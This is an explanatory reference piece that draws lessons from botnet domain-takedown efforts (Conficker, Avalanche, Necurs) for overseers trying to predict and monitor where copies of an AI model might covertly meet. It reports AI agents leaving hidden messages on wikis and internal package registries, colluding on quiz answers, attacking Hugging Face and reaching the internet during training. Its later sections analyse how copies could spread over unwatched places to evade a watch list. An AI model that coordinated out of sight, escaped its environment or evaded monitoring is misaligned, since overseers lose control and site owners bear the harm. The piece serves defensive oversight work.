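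Each machine with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. If it picked them at random, a single name registered by the author would reach 1% of the machines on a given day, and ten names would reach about 10%. A name that defenders missed therefore did less damage than before, when every machine tried the whole list. But the new version could pass updates directly from one infected machine to another, so reaching 1% might have been enough.

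Meanwhile, the group made mistakes with the shorter lists. On 10 and 17 March it failed to register names that the older versions would try, and more machines upgraded to the new version. The Rendon Group gives the number of missed names as two in one place and three in another. The two older versions computed nearly 30,000 names in February and March, so the group covered about 99.99% of them, but the malware's author still reached machines through the ones it missed. Nearly a million computers upgraded in total, some of them before these mistakes.

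On 1 April the defenders blocked all the names, and nothing happened. About a week later, the author updated infected machines through the direct connections between them, which blocking names could not prevent. The update installed a program that sent spam and tried to sell fake antivirus software, then removed itself in May.

### What the defenders thought had worked

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the working group. All but one considered it at least a qualified success at slowing the worm and keeping the author from using the botnet for a major attack. They gave much of the credit to ICANN and the national registries.

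These people were judging their own work, and the Rendon Group adds that the malware's author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest". The author may have given up because of the blocking or the publicity, or may never have planned a major attack. So although the defenders blocked several million domain names, we don't know how much harm this prevented.

The failures are clearer. At least five million computers remained infected, and members who had hoped to clean them called that effort things like an "absolute failure". Nobody identified the malware's author. The members were volunteers, often with full-time jobs. They had little time to check the lists twice, and nobody could hold them to account for a mistake. Several suggested paying two or three people to do the daily work.

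The defenders had also expected a short campaign. One member said that nobody started a technical task that would have taken six months because nobody thought the group would still exist by then. As long as infected machines kept computing new names, the group had to keep blocking them. Some national registries eventually stopped helping with the longest lists. Checking names that already had owners took the registries a lot of time, and the fee waiver didn't reduce that work.

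Piscitello, who worked on security at ICANN, concluded that having registries block lists of names doesn't scale. A malware author can add names and domain endings by changing a few lines of code, but defenders have to persuade another organisation for each new ending.

### Generated names that belong to somebody

Conficker's algorithm sometimes produced a domain name that an innocent person or company already owned. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, and infected machines were due to contact it on 13 March 2009. Traffic from millions of machines might have slowed the airline's website or knocked it offline, so Southwest redirected the domain to one of the group's sinkholes. The group also shut down a few legitimate sites by mistake but quickly restored them.

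Accidental matches like these became a larger problem with Avalanche, a service that hosted servers and registered domains for 21 families of malware. Police and prosecutors from around the world dismantled it on 30 November 2016. The infected machines continued to compute new names, so investigators dealt with a new batch each year and had handled more than 4.3 million names by 2019. *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* (Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues, 2020) describes how they treated each name. The registry blocked names that nobody had registered. Investigators seized names that seemed to belong to criminals and left alone those whose owners seemed innocent.

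The great majority of names had no owner. Of about 850,000 names a year, somebody had already registered 3,719 in 2017 and 2,010 in 2018:

| Owner of the name | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent person or organisation | 1,397 | 1,014 |
| Criminal | 1,145 | 402 |
| Security researchers running a sinkhole | 1,177 | 594 |

Innocent owners outnumbered criminals in both years, partly because some of the algorithms built names from ordinary words, such as "researchmadness.com", or produced short names that happened to mean something, such as "arbres.com" (French for "trees"). If investigators had seized every registered name on the 2018 list, they would have taken more than two innocent names for each criminal one.

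Prosecutors first sorted these names by hand. Le Pochat and colleagues trained software to help sort them using 36 clues, such as how long the owner had held the name and whether the site had many visitors. The software couldn't look for signs of an attack because investigators had to act before one started. It also couldn't visit the sites because the criminals might notice.

Software trained on the 2017 decisions classified 84.3% of the 2018 names correctly, compared with 96.3% for software trained and tested on different names from 2018. The differences between innocent and criminal owners had evidently changed within a year. When people classified 15% of the new names first and then checked the software's least certain decisions, accuracy rose to 97.6%, and people classified only about a third of the names in total. In 2019, the software saved investigators 76.9% of the manual work.

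Even with this accuracy, a takedown can fail, because a botnet needs only one name. At the error rates Le Pochat and colleagues report, investigators working through the 2018 list would leave about ten names with criminals and seize about 23 from innocent owners. Warning the owners first would help the innocent ones, but it would probably also make the takedown less likely to succeed, as a commenter points out in Susam's *Comments on Sinkholed* (2019), a discussion of one such owner's case.

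### Seized names that slipped away

Defenders can also lose control of a name after seizing it. A seized name leads to a sinkhole only because its records point to a name server that the defenders run, and that server has its own domain name. If the defenders forget to renew the server's name, somebody else can register it and decide where all the seized names that depend on it lead.

Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Cracking the Wall of Confinement* that the Conficker Working Group let three of its server names expire in February 2011 and that other people later registered them. When the first new owner took over in May, 88,392 seized names still pointed to that server. In July 2018, 29,677 seized names, all under .info, still pointed to the old servers. The researchers gave the list to the .info registry.

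It is unclear what the new owners did with the traffic. They could have seen which machines connected, and a list of computers with years-old infections is useful to other criminals. But they couldn't simply have sent Conficker machines new instructions, because the worm accepted only files digitally signed by its author.

Alowaisheq and colleagues also took control of a domain that the FBI had seized. Its records still pointed to a cloud service that the FBI had apparently stopped using. Other domains went back on sale while they were still dangerous. Of the domains defenders had taken down in the previous ten months, 14% were already available to buy. One illegal pharmacy lost the same domain three times between 2008 and 2017. The domain apparently had the same owner each time, since the contact address never changed.

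These names had all been on somebody's list, and the defenders had seized them. The defenders then lost them because nobody was responsible for renewing a server name or updating a record years later.

### Necurs and the value of registering a few names

By 2020, defenders had learned to combine blocking with far fewer registrations. The Necurs botnet had infected more than nine million computers since 2012 and sent spam and other malware. In March 2020, Microsoft and the security company Bitsight acted against it with help from Shadowserver, a non-profit that runs sinkholes and notifies victims. Microsoft's *New action to disrupt world's largest online criminal network* reports that the company predicted more than six million domain names that Necurs would compute over the next 25 months.

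Most of the legal and diplomatic work was getting the registries to act. Shadowserver's *Has the Sun Set on the Necurs Botnet* counts 6.1 million domain names under 42 top-level domains. A New York court order covered five registries in the United States, and Shadowserver persuaded 22 national registries elsewhere to help voluntarily. Necurs also used .bit, a blockchain-based naming system with no central registry to block names.

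To see the infected machines through a sinkhole, the defenders registered a subset of those names, chosen so that every machine would try at least one of them every day. About a thousand registrations a year were enough, or roughly one name in 3,000. Blocking, by contrast, has to cover every name the criminal might register.

The sinkholes recorded about 155,000 internet addresses a day. Shadowserver could pass them to national response teams covering 136 countries and to more than 4,600 network owners. Its records of earlier botnets show that such warnings have had uneven results. The number of infected addresses halved within a day for one version of the Kelihos botnet and in about three months for Grum. For Andromeda, it rose from 1.4 million in December 2017 to 3.6 million in September 2019. Even a fall doesn't prove the warnings worked, because people also replace old computers.

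Results from research on takedowns in general are also mixed. Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) examined several past takedowns and found that some had worked, while others had no significant long-term effect.

### Lists that defenders can't compute early

Besides generating a longer list, malware developers can make an algorithm harder to block by changing its inputs. Le Pochat and colleagues distinguish algorithms whose inputs defenders know in advance from those with an input that nobody knows yet. The malware family Bedep, for example, used exchange rates as seeds, so a defender with a complete copy of the algorithm still couldn't compute next month's list.

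Both sides have to wait for the seed, but the criminal then needs to register only one name. The defenders have to compute the list, check whether any of the names already belong to innocent owners, and get every registry to act before the infected machines try the names. Piscitello warned that even a one-day wait for a court order could delay the response to Conficker, whose lists defenders knew well in advance. With an unpredictable seed, the same wait might use up all the time defenders have.

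Malware authors can also make the domain names look more like ordinary ones. Innocent people will then already own more of the names, so defenders have to investigate more owners and the criminal has fewer names left to register.

Avalanche's malware didn't use unpredictable seeds, so in 2019 investigators could work out its domains five years ahead. The large numbers in these cases come from botnets whose domain lists defenders could compute, so they are little evidence of how well the method works when defenders can't compute the lists.

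### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Registries can now register a generated domain name themselves, reserve it so that nobody can register it, or send its traffic to a sinkhole. They can also let a criminal register it and then disable it, which may leave evidence of who the criminal is. After Conficker, ICANN created a formal procedure for exempting registries from contract terms that would interfere with these measures.

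Coordination has changed less. Investigators still have to contact each registry separately, according to ICANN's *Preliminary Issue Report on a PDP on DNS Abuse* (2025), and no central body distributes the lists. The report describes such attacks as rare but serious, which may explain why nobody has built a permanent system. Most commenters on the report wanted ICANN to keep working on coordination, but they disagreed about whether the result should be a binding policy or recommended practices.

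At the March 2026 meeting, registry representatives suggested that ICANN could connect investigators with registries and grant contract waivers to many registries at once. By June, governments were also asking for a central mechanism, which GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026) lists among their priorities. That month, webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026) described the work on generated domains as moving faster than a parallel proposal about customers with several abusive domains.

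John Crain of ICANN, who worked on Conficker, recalled at the March meeting that "we were kind of making it up as we went along". He also thought that the industry had concentrated on blocking communication, while the police and security researchers cared more about finding victims. When a registry only blocks a name, the infected machines have no server to contact, so they leave no record that could help identify the victims.

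### How far the comparison with model copies goes

An overseer who wants to know where copies of a model will meet has a similar task, but it differs in almost every detail:

| | Malware domains | Copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the prediction | The algorithm, which gives an exact list | The model, which gives an estimated probability for each option |
| What the choice depends on | A seed that all the machines share, usually the date | A context that differs from copy to copy |
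| Size of the candidate list | From 250 names a day to millions over a few years | Often a few favourites, plus an unknown number of rare options |
| Innocent users | Owners of the few generated names already in use | Anybody who uses the same site, folder or file name |
| Authority to act | Registries' cooperation and sometimes a court order | The overseer's own authority on its systems, and the owner's permission elsewhere |
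| Adaptation | The author rewrites the algorithm | Copies move to other options, and updates or precedent change their favourites |

A developer has the model's weights but can't use them to compute next week's meeting places, because next week's copies don't have their contexts yet. Bedep's exchange rates were also unknown in advance, but every infected machine used the same rates and so generated the same list of domains, whereas each copy of the model has its own context.

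Defenders can also check a DGA list for completeness by comparing it with the names an infected machine tries. If a name is missing, they made a mistake and can correct it. An overseer who makes no mistakes will still have an incomplete list. In the earlier example with 200 samples, about 20% of new choices would be file names the overseer had never seen.

An incomplete list would fail against a botnet. If defenders blocked 80% of the names, the criminal could compute the full list, see which names were still free and register one of them. Copies that choose by default salience don't look for gaps in a watch list. In the same example, the four most common file names accounted for 80% of choices but more than 99% of the matches between two copies. An incomplete list is therefore much more useful against copies than against a criminal, unless closing the most popular places makes the copies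 move to places that aren't on the list.

Innocent use is a bigger problem for the overseer than it was for the Avalanche investigators. Fewer than one in 200 of the Avalanche names had an owner, so investigators could assume that a generated name was dangerous and look for exceptions. Copies tend to choose names like "notes.md" because they are obvious, and ordinary users choose them for the same reason, so finding a file with a predicted name is weak evidence that copies are using it to communicate.

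Unlike the Conficker group, the overseer controls the machines. The group had to keep blocking domain names because it couldn't clean millions of other people's computers. A developer can change the instructions of the copies it runs, or stop running them. But if it has published the model's weights, it can't do this for copies that other people download and run.

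## Choosing whether to close, occupy or watch a predicted place

Suppose copies meant to work alone share a folder, and sampling shows that many of them would leave notes for one another there in a file called "notes.md". The overseer could remove the copies' write access to the folder, or create the file first and lock it. The overseer could also leave the folder alone and watch which copies use the file, or vary the copies' labels, prompts or models so that fewer of them choose the same name.

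| Response | What it stops | What the overseer learns | Main cost | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove write access | All messages in that place | Which copies tried to write there, if the system logs failed attempts | Ordinary work that needs the place | Notes turn up somewhere else |
| Reserve the name | Messages under that exact name | Which copies came looking for it | Upkeep of every reserved name | Notes turn up under similar names |
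| Watch quietly | Nothing, unless somebody acts on an alert | What the copies write and who reads it | Checking alerts, and any harm in the meantime | Copies share information without causing an alert |
| Vary the defaults | Some matches between copies | Very little | Less consistent work and more versions to test | Fresh samples match as often as before |

If the copies don't need the place for their work, removing write access to it is usually best, because the overseer doesn't have to predict the exact name.

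Whether they close, occupy or watch the predicted places, the overseer also needs a test that can detect sharing in places nobody predicted. They could put a different random value in each run's files, like the random answers in the quiz by Tan and colleagues. If a value from one run turns up in another, information has passed between them. The test misses copies that share other information but not these values.

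### Where the copies go when a place closes

The overseer estimates displacement by rerunning the contexts saved from the original sampling with the first choice closed, then comparing the new distribution of choices with the old one. The closure should look the same as it will in deployment, because a copy that gets an error message may behave differently from one that never sees the folder. The overseer should record each copy's later attempts and count the copies that give up.

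The wiki titles that Tan and colleagues recorded show how much the second choices matter. Suppose somebody closes a model's favourite title, and the copies that would have chosen it spread over the other titles in the existing proportions. If the favourite had probability p₁ and the match probability was M, the new match probability is

M′ = (M − p₁²) / (1 − p₁)²

Closing a predicted place helps most when the copies' second choices are scattered. Qwen3-8B chose its most common title 51.3% of the time and spread its other choices over 13 titles. Closing the most common title would lower the probability that two copies match from 0.30 to 0.17. Gemma 3 27B used only two titles, so closing the more common one would send every copy to the other and raise the probability of a match from 0.64 to 1.

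These calculations use choices that copies made while every title was open. Gemma's copies might invent a third title instead, so the overseer has to run the test.

In a large group, closing one title may not help even if the second choices are scattered. Suppose 64 Qwen holders all post, and Qwen's ten least common titles are equally popular. Closing one title would raise a seeker's chance of finding a note from about 94% to about 97%, because each remaining title would attract more holders and the seeker would be less likely to choose one that nobody has written on.

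Closing a predicted place works better if it makes some copies give up. This is realistic, since about a third of the Qwen copies that found only their own note on the first page they read stopped using the wiki. If half of Gemma's copies gave up and the rest all moved to the second title, two copies would meet 25% of the time, compared with 64% before the closure.

While a moderator was deleting pages on DSEwiki, one agent posted a notice naming the backup page to try if the current one vanished, according to Willison's timeline, so the agents didn't have to guess where to go next. A test with fresh copies in an empty folder would miss this kind of displacement. The overseer should also run a version in which the copies read one another's messages before the place closes.

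The moderator could only delete pages one at a time. The developer could have removed the agents' ability to write to any website, which would have left them far fewer places to go.

### Reserving a name

Reserving a name is useful when ordinary work requires a place to stay open. If the copies have to save reports in the shared folder, the overseer can't make the folder read-only, but can create a locked "notes.md" there and log every attempt to open or change it.

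In the earlier example with 200 samples, this would block the first choice of 45% of copies but wouldn't affect the 10% that chose "Notes.md". Reserving the four most common names would block 80% of first choices, and the overseer would then have to sample again to see which names those copies chose instead.

The contents of the placeholder need testing too. A notice that forbids sharing answers might give copies the idea of sharing them, since Gemma's copies colluded less when the prompt didn't mention a rule against collusion. An empty file may be safer. Somebody also has to maintain the placeholders, which is easy to neglect, as the Conficker defenders did when they let their server names expire.

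### Watching places that innocent runs also use

Watching a predicted place is worthwhile if the overseer needs to learn something about the deployed copies that sampling can't show, such as what they do with the notes they find. But it is practical only in places that innocent runs seldom use.

Suppose that in a million runs, 100 coordinate, and the watch list catches 80 of them. If 0.5% of the innocent runs also touch the watched places, there are about 5,000 false alarms, and only 1.6% of the alerts are real. If 0.001% of the innocent runs touch those places, there are about 10 false alarms, and 89% of the alerts are real.

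Checking every alert at ten minutes each would take about 850 hours in the first case and 15 hours in the second. The other 20 coordinating runs go undetected in both cases, and a random sample of 1,000 runs would have only about a 2% chance of including one of them.

The overseer can't always reduce false alerts by watching more obscure places, because the copies, like innocent runs, are less likely to go there. It may work better to raise an alert only when one run reads a file that another run wrote and the two have no task in common. Suppose this rule keeps 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones. Even if 0.5% of innocent runs touch the watched places, the rule would reduce the real alerts from 80 to 72 and the false ones from 5,000 to 50, so 59% of the remaining alerts would be real.

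Heavy use of one unusual place isn't proof of coordination. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents running on Tencent's cloud platform. The agents made more than 2,600 attempts to get data from a map service and used a public security-scanning site in the process. They behaved alike, but the investigators found no evidence that they coordinated in real time. An overseer who only counted visits to the scanning site might have mistaken it for a meeting place.

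The overseer can check what a watch list misses by replaying runs in which copies are known to have shared information. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system in a similar way, by replaying a small set of internal deployments in which a model had pursued misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity.

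### Evidence that encourages later copies

An overseer who wants more evidence might leave the copies' messages where they are, but later copies may then treat them as precedent. The 64-copy page that Tan and colleagues planted raised posting by Gemma's copies from about 20% to 63%. With only the copies' answers on the page, posting rose to 46%, and with only their requests for answers, it rose to 30%. Deleting the answers and leaving the requests would therefore have weakened the effect without removing it.

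Qwen3-8B responded to different messages. Planted answers didn't raise its posting rate, but 16 planted notes written in the style of its seekers raised it from 79% to 88%. So the overseer can't assume any particular kind of message is safe to leave in place.

These effects have been measured only for a quiz on a wiki. Messages in a company's shared folder might encourage other models in the same way, and the overseer can reasonably act on that assumption until they have tested it.

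The overseer can avoid the problem by saving each message to a private log and removing it before another copy reads it. The log preserves what copies write but doesn't show how other copies would respond. The overseer can study those responses using test copies in a closed environment, without putting anyone else at risk. If the overseer does leave messages in a live place, they should analyse later arrivals separately, since those copies may be following precedent instead of default salience.

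Waiting for more evidence is hardest to justify when the messages could help copies do serious harm. Hundreds of the agents that used OpenAI's package registry as a message board went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the attack that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Making the copies' defaults differ

Tan and colleagues suggest reducing collusion by making the copies' default titles diverge, for example by mixing models that favour different titles. They calculate that two copies drawn from an equal mix of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma choose the same title 17% of the time, compared with an average of 43% when both are copies of the same one of these models. In groups of 16, mixes of the three colluded 9 to 16 points less than the weighted average of the single-model groups. The overseer would still need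 to watch the titles each model favours, because copies of the same model can find one another there.

Varying the prompt is less dependable. When each Qwen3-8B copy held one quiz answer instead of two, the copies chose their most common title more often, and collusion rose by 9 to 18 points in groups with the same number of holders. The same change lowered Gemma's collusion rate from 34% to 24% in the smallest groups. An overseer who varies prompts without first sampling the model's responses to the new versions could therefore make copies match more often.

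Labels are easier to change, but the evidence for them is indirect. The copies that Yuan and colleagues named A0 and A1 were much better at choosing different targets, but separating served their goal. Copies trying to meet might ignore their labels, just as copies in the same study mostly overcame a reversed list once told to work out a shared order.

Varying the defaults is also less effective in a large deployment. Suppose labels divide 1,000 copies into ten equal groups, each with its own favourite names. Two copies chosen at random then match only about a tenth as often, but each copy still has 99 others in its group and needs to find a note from only one of them.

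### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI's published changes mostly close places, with monitoring as a backup. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes stronger isolation from the internet and the removal of shared services that might be vulnerable. Removing a shared service also closes a possible meeting place, even if nobody had predicted that copies would use it.

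According to the same document, OpenAI now monitors these runs with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

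Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that a model in training reached the internet in September. Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. An overseer who chooses to watch a place should therefore test both the alert and the response to it.

OpenAI announced in October that it would stop giving frontier models live internet access during training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the change to a series of incidents, and *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models now use a stored copy of the web. Without access to the live web, agents can't leave messages for one another there. But a copy saved after June could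 still contain the messages that earlier agents left on DSEwiki, unless OpenAI removed them.

Cutting off the internet doesn't close places inside the company's own network. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models used an internal package repository to exchange requests and answers across separate training samples. OpenAI also had its strongest models test the boundaries of the new training environment, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists communication across isolated tasks among their findings.

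The company tightened its shutdown procedures in November. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

To judge how well these changes work, outsiders would need to know how often copies tried to communicate before and after each one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Those documents would be a natural place to report predicted meeting places and the results of displacement tests.

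### Places that belong to somebody else

A developer can choose freely among these responses on its own systems, but if it quietly watches somebody else's website, the owner has to deal with the messages. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator of DSEwiki spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting pages, a total of tens of hours.

If copies might write to a public site, the developer should remove their ability to do so and warn the owner. The warning should include the dates, names and phrases that would help the owner find the posts, and ideally an offer to help clean them up. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. The company didn't directly answer when Reuters asked whether it was contacting site owners.

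Reserving a page on a public wiki also requires the owner's permission, because the owner would see the page as another unwanted edit even if the developer regards it as a precaution.

Public disclosure can take longer than a private warning. Under the process Fried and Sabin describe, OpenAI will report a case within six business days if it is ready to disclose, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, though OpenAI may publish an initial notice before the investigation ends. Site owners shouldn't have to wait for the full report, because they may be able to delete messages or block further edits immediately.

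Existing rules don't clearly require a developer to report a case like DSEwiki. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category.

Outside investigators also depend on the developer for logs. Fortune reported that OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research to review the Hugging Face attack but set the terms of the review. The investigators had only a few days at OpenAI's offices, and the review covered roughly the week of the breach. It left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after that period. A review of such a short period can't detect displacement, because investigators would need logs from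 after the closure, including logs of failed attempts to use the closed place.

Anyone who finds a meeting place on the open web can save the public pages and tell the site's owner and the developer. Eicher and colleagues went further and left text on their own website for the agents on Tencent's cloud, then questioned those that replied. This avoided imposing on another site's owner, but from then on the agents' behaviour was partly a response to the investigators. The site's owner decides whether to delete messages, but should save them first because they may be the only record outside the developer's logs.

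## What changes when the copies expect to be watched

A watch list works best when the copies don't expect one. Copies trying to find one another go to the most obvious place, and an overseer can identify that place by sampling the same model. If the copies expect the overseer to look there, they have a reason to avoid it, just as malware authors abandoned addresses that the police could seize.

But copies that need to meet can't just choose places at random. Somebody hiding alone can pick one of a thousand places at random, and a seeker who checks ten will find them only 1% of the time. Two copies that do the same will be almost as hard to find, but they will also miss each other 999 times in 1,000. To meet more often, they have to favour some places over others, and the overseer can measure any preference they share.

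### Hide-and-seek with four boxes

Hide-and-seek experiments show how people choose when someone is trying to guess their choice, although the hider isn't also trying to coordinate with a partner. *Naive Strategies in Competitive Games* (Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller, 1995) describes a game in which one player hides a prize in one of four boxes in a row and the other opens a single box. Both players know that the boxes are labeled A, B, A and A. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses every box with equal probability, so the seeker finds the prize 25% of the time.

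Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, compiled the choices that people made in this game and five close variants:

| Players | First box (A) | Second box (B) | Third box (A) | Fourth box (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 hiders, this game | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| 62 seekers, this game | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |
| 624 hiders, all six versions | 22% | 21% | 37% | 21% |
| 560 seekers, all six versions | 18% | 21% | 46% | 15% |

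The variants moved the B, numbered the boxes from 1 to 4, or replaced the prize with a mine that the seeker wants to avoid. In the last two rows, equivalent boxes line up, and "hider" means whichever player wants to avoid a match.

The B stands out because of its label and the end boxes because of their position, so the third box is the least conspicuous. Hiders chose it more often than any other box, and seekers looked there even more often. If we pair the players of the original game at random, the seeker finds the prize 32% of the time. A seeker who had seen the table and always opened the third box would find the prize 40% of the time.

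People may therefore choose a place because it is the only one that doesn't stand out. An overseer who expects copies to hide should consider adding such places to the watch list, even if copies that don't expect to be watched would rarely choose them.

Rubinstein and colleagues took the results as a sign that players weren't thinking strategically. In their view, people tend to avoid the ends of a row, and the hiders either didn't expect seekers to do the same or didn't realise why it mattered. Another possible explanation was that seekers do well because the hider has to move first. The games with a mine ruled this out, because their results were close to those of the prize games with the roles reversed, which showed that what mattered was which player wanted to match.

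### A strategic explanation

Crawford and Iriberri doubted that such a regular pattern could come from players who weren't thinking about their opponents. In their level-k model, level-0 players favour the conspicuous boxes whether they are hiding or seeking. Nobody in the estimated model actually plays this way, but it is where everyone else's reasoning starts:

| Level | Estimated share of players | Where hiders put the prize | Where seekers look |
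|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | Third box | Either end |
| 2 | 32% | Second or third box | Third box |
| 3 | 24% | Any box except the third | Second or third box |
| 4 | 25% | Either end | Any box except the third |

A level-1 hider avoids the conspicuous boxes and hides in the third. A level-2 seeker expects this and opens the third, so a level-3 hider avoids it. With these shares, the model predicts that 35% of hiders and 44% of seekers choose the third box, close to the 37% and 46% in the pooled data. It also explains why seekers favour that box more than hiders do, without assuming that hiders and seekers are different kinds of people.

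A rival model keeps the equilibrium but assumes that seekers like conspicuous boxes and hiders dislike them. It fits the pooled data slightly better, but only if the hiders' dislike is nearly twice as strong as the seekers' liking, which no theory explains. When Crawford and Iriberri fitted each model to one version of the game and used it to predict the other five, the level-k model had the smaller average squared error, 0.0034 compared with 0.0042.

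They also applied the estimated shares to a card game in which each player holds an ace, a two, a three and a joker. In equilibrium, both players choose the joker 40% of the time. In the first round, 56% of players in one role and 64% in the other chose it. The level-k model predicted between 49% and 56%, depending on the role and on how strongly the joker and the ace stand out. It correctly predicted that players would choose the joker more often than in equilibrium, but underestimated the 64%.

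Critics have questioned what counts as conspicuous. Wolff (2017), in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, tried four measures of salience, and the model didn't explain people's behaviour with any of them. Crawford acknowledges that hiders chose the ends more often in the later experiment by Hargreaves Heap and colleagues, though seekers still favoured the equivalent of the third box. Crawford also mentions a study in which people played both roles, and their level of reasoning carried over from one role to the other only to a limited extent.

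An overseer with access to the model doesn't have to settle this dispute. The overseer can sample fresh copies that believe somebody is watching, and their choices already reflect however many steps of reasoning they go through. The copies must have that belief, because the people in Hargreaves Heap's experiment chose very differently when hiding than when trying to match.

People are still predictable when they try to hide, and in Li and Camerer's picture games seekers also found hiders more often than they would in equilibrium. But a copy might randomise much better than a person, so the overseer needs to know the worst case.

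### How often two copies could meet unwatched

Two copies can meet unwatched only so often if the overseer knows their choice probabilities. The following bound is this reference's own calculation, not a published result.

Suppose the overseer watches the *w* likeliest places, and let *c* be the probability that a copy chooses the *w*-th of them.

1. Each watched place has a probability of at least *c*, so the watched places together have at least *wc*. That leaves at most 1 − *wc* for all the unwatched places.
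2. Each unwatched place has a probability *p* of at most *c*. Two copies both choose it with probability *p*², which is at most *c* × *p*.
3. Adding these up over the unwatched places, two copies meet unwatched with probability at most *c*(1 − *wc*).
4. This expression is largest when *c* = 1/(2*w*), where it equals 1/(4*w*).

An overseer who watches ten places can therefore keep unwatched meetings between two copies to at most 2.5%. The copies reach this limit by spreading evenly over 20 places, twice as many as the overseer watches. If they use fewer places, the overseer sees more of their meetings, and if they use more, they miss each other more often:

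| Places the copies use equally | Chance that two copies meet | Chance that they meet unwatched |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0% |
| 15 | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.9% |

The same limit applies to copies of two different models, as long as the overseer watches the *w* places where they are most likely to meet. The argument still works when *p* is the square root of the product of the two models' probabilities for a place, because these square roots never add up to more than one.

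Copies that don't expect to be watched meet unwatched much less often than the limit allows. With the wiki titles that Tan and colleagues recorded, watching the three titles Qwen3-8B chose most often would reduce the rate of unwatched meetings to about 1.1%, compared with a limit of 8.3%. Watching both of Gemma 3 27B's titles would leave no unwatched meetings.

Spreading out also makes the copies less likely to choose the same title, even when nobody is watching. Two Qwen copies choose the same title 30% of the time by default, but would do so only 5% of the time if they spread evenly over 20 titles to avoid a watcher. Expecting a watch list could therefore be enough to reduce sharing, though the overseer would have to test whether mentioning one also prompts some copies to try it.

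### Why the bound is less reassuring for a large group

Sixteen copies form 120 pairs. With ten watched places, the bound for each pair is 2.5%, so there could be up to three unwatched matches on average. The overseer would have to watch 300 places to lower that limit to 0.1.

| Copies | Pairs | Unwatched matches the bound allows, ten places watched | Places to watch for an average of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
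| 2 | 1 | 0.025 | 3 |
| 16 | 120 | 3 | 300 |
| 128 | 8,128 | 203 | 20,320 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 12,488 | about 1.25 million |

The number of matches varies, but a group of 16 that averages three would seldom have none. If each copy is equally likely to choose any of 20 places and the overseer watches ten, at least two copies meet unwatched about 92% of the time. If the average is 0.1 matches, copies meet unwatched at most 10% of the time.

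Some of these matches are useless to the copies. If eight of the 16 copies have an answer and the other eight need it, only the 64 pairs with one of each matter, and under the bound, up to 1.6 of them could match unwatched. Counting only these pairs lowers the total, but their number still grows with the square of the group's size.

How serious this is depends on where the copies can write. A company can log every file that copies create on its own file system, so watching 300 or 20,000 names takes little more work than watching ten, though each extra name may bring false alerts. An overseer can't do that on the open web, so it makes more sense there to limit where copies can write or how many of them work on the same task.

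### What the bound assumes

The bound holds only if the overseer's probabilities are right. Suppose the overseer watches ten places but has missed one that each copy chooses 30% of the time. Two copies then meet there unwatched 9% of the time, more than three times the bound. A sample of 200 would almost certainly reveal that place, unless the test failed to reproduce the conditions of deployment or the copies behaved differently because they suspected a test.

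The bound also assumes that the copies share no information hidden from the overseer. If they do, their choices can be linked in ways the overseer's probabilities don't show, and no such bound holds. Information the overseer also has, such as the task, is less of a problem. If copies name their pages after the task, the overseer should make a separate list for each task, because averaging over all tasks would make each name look rare.

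Game theorists have studied the general form of this problem. In *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, von Stengel and Koller (1997) introduced a solution for games in which several players with the same goal face one adversary. Each team member may choose at random, but the members can't link their random choices. The team's best plan earns the most against the adversary's best reply. The later paper *Team-Maxmin Equilibrium* notes that this solution suits security problems in which one side controls several resources that can't communicate.

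Here the copies are the team and the overseer is the adversary. If there are at least 2*w* places, two copies following the team's best plan can achieve exactly 1/(4*w*). But any 2*w* places will do, so the payoffs give the copies no reason to prefer one set to another. With *w* = 10, they would have to settle on the same 20 places out of perhaps thousands without talking. This is another focal-point problem, so real copies will probably fall short of the bound.

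Who has to commit first also matters. In a two-player zero-sum game, neither player loses anything by announcing in advance the probabilities with which they will choose. According to the lecture notes for *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021), this is no longer true when one side is a team that can't communicate. The notes also rank such a team below teams that can communicate, which is why the assumption about hidden information is important.

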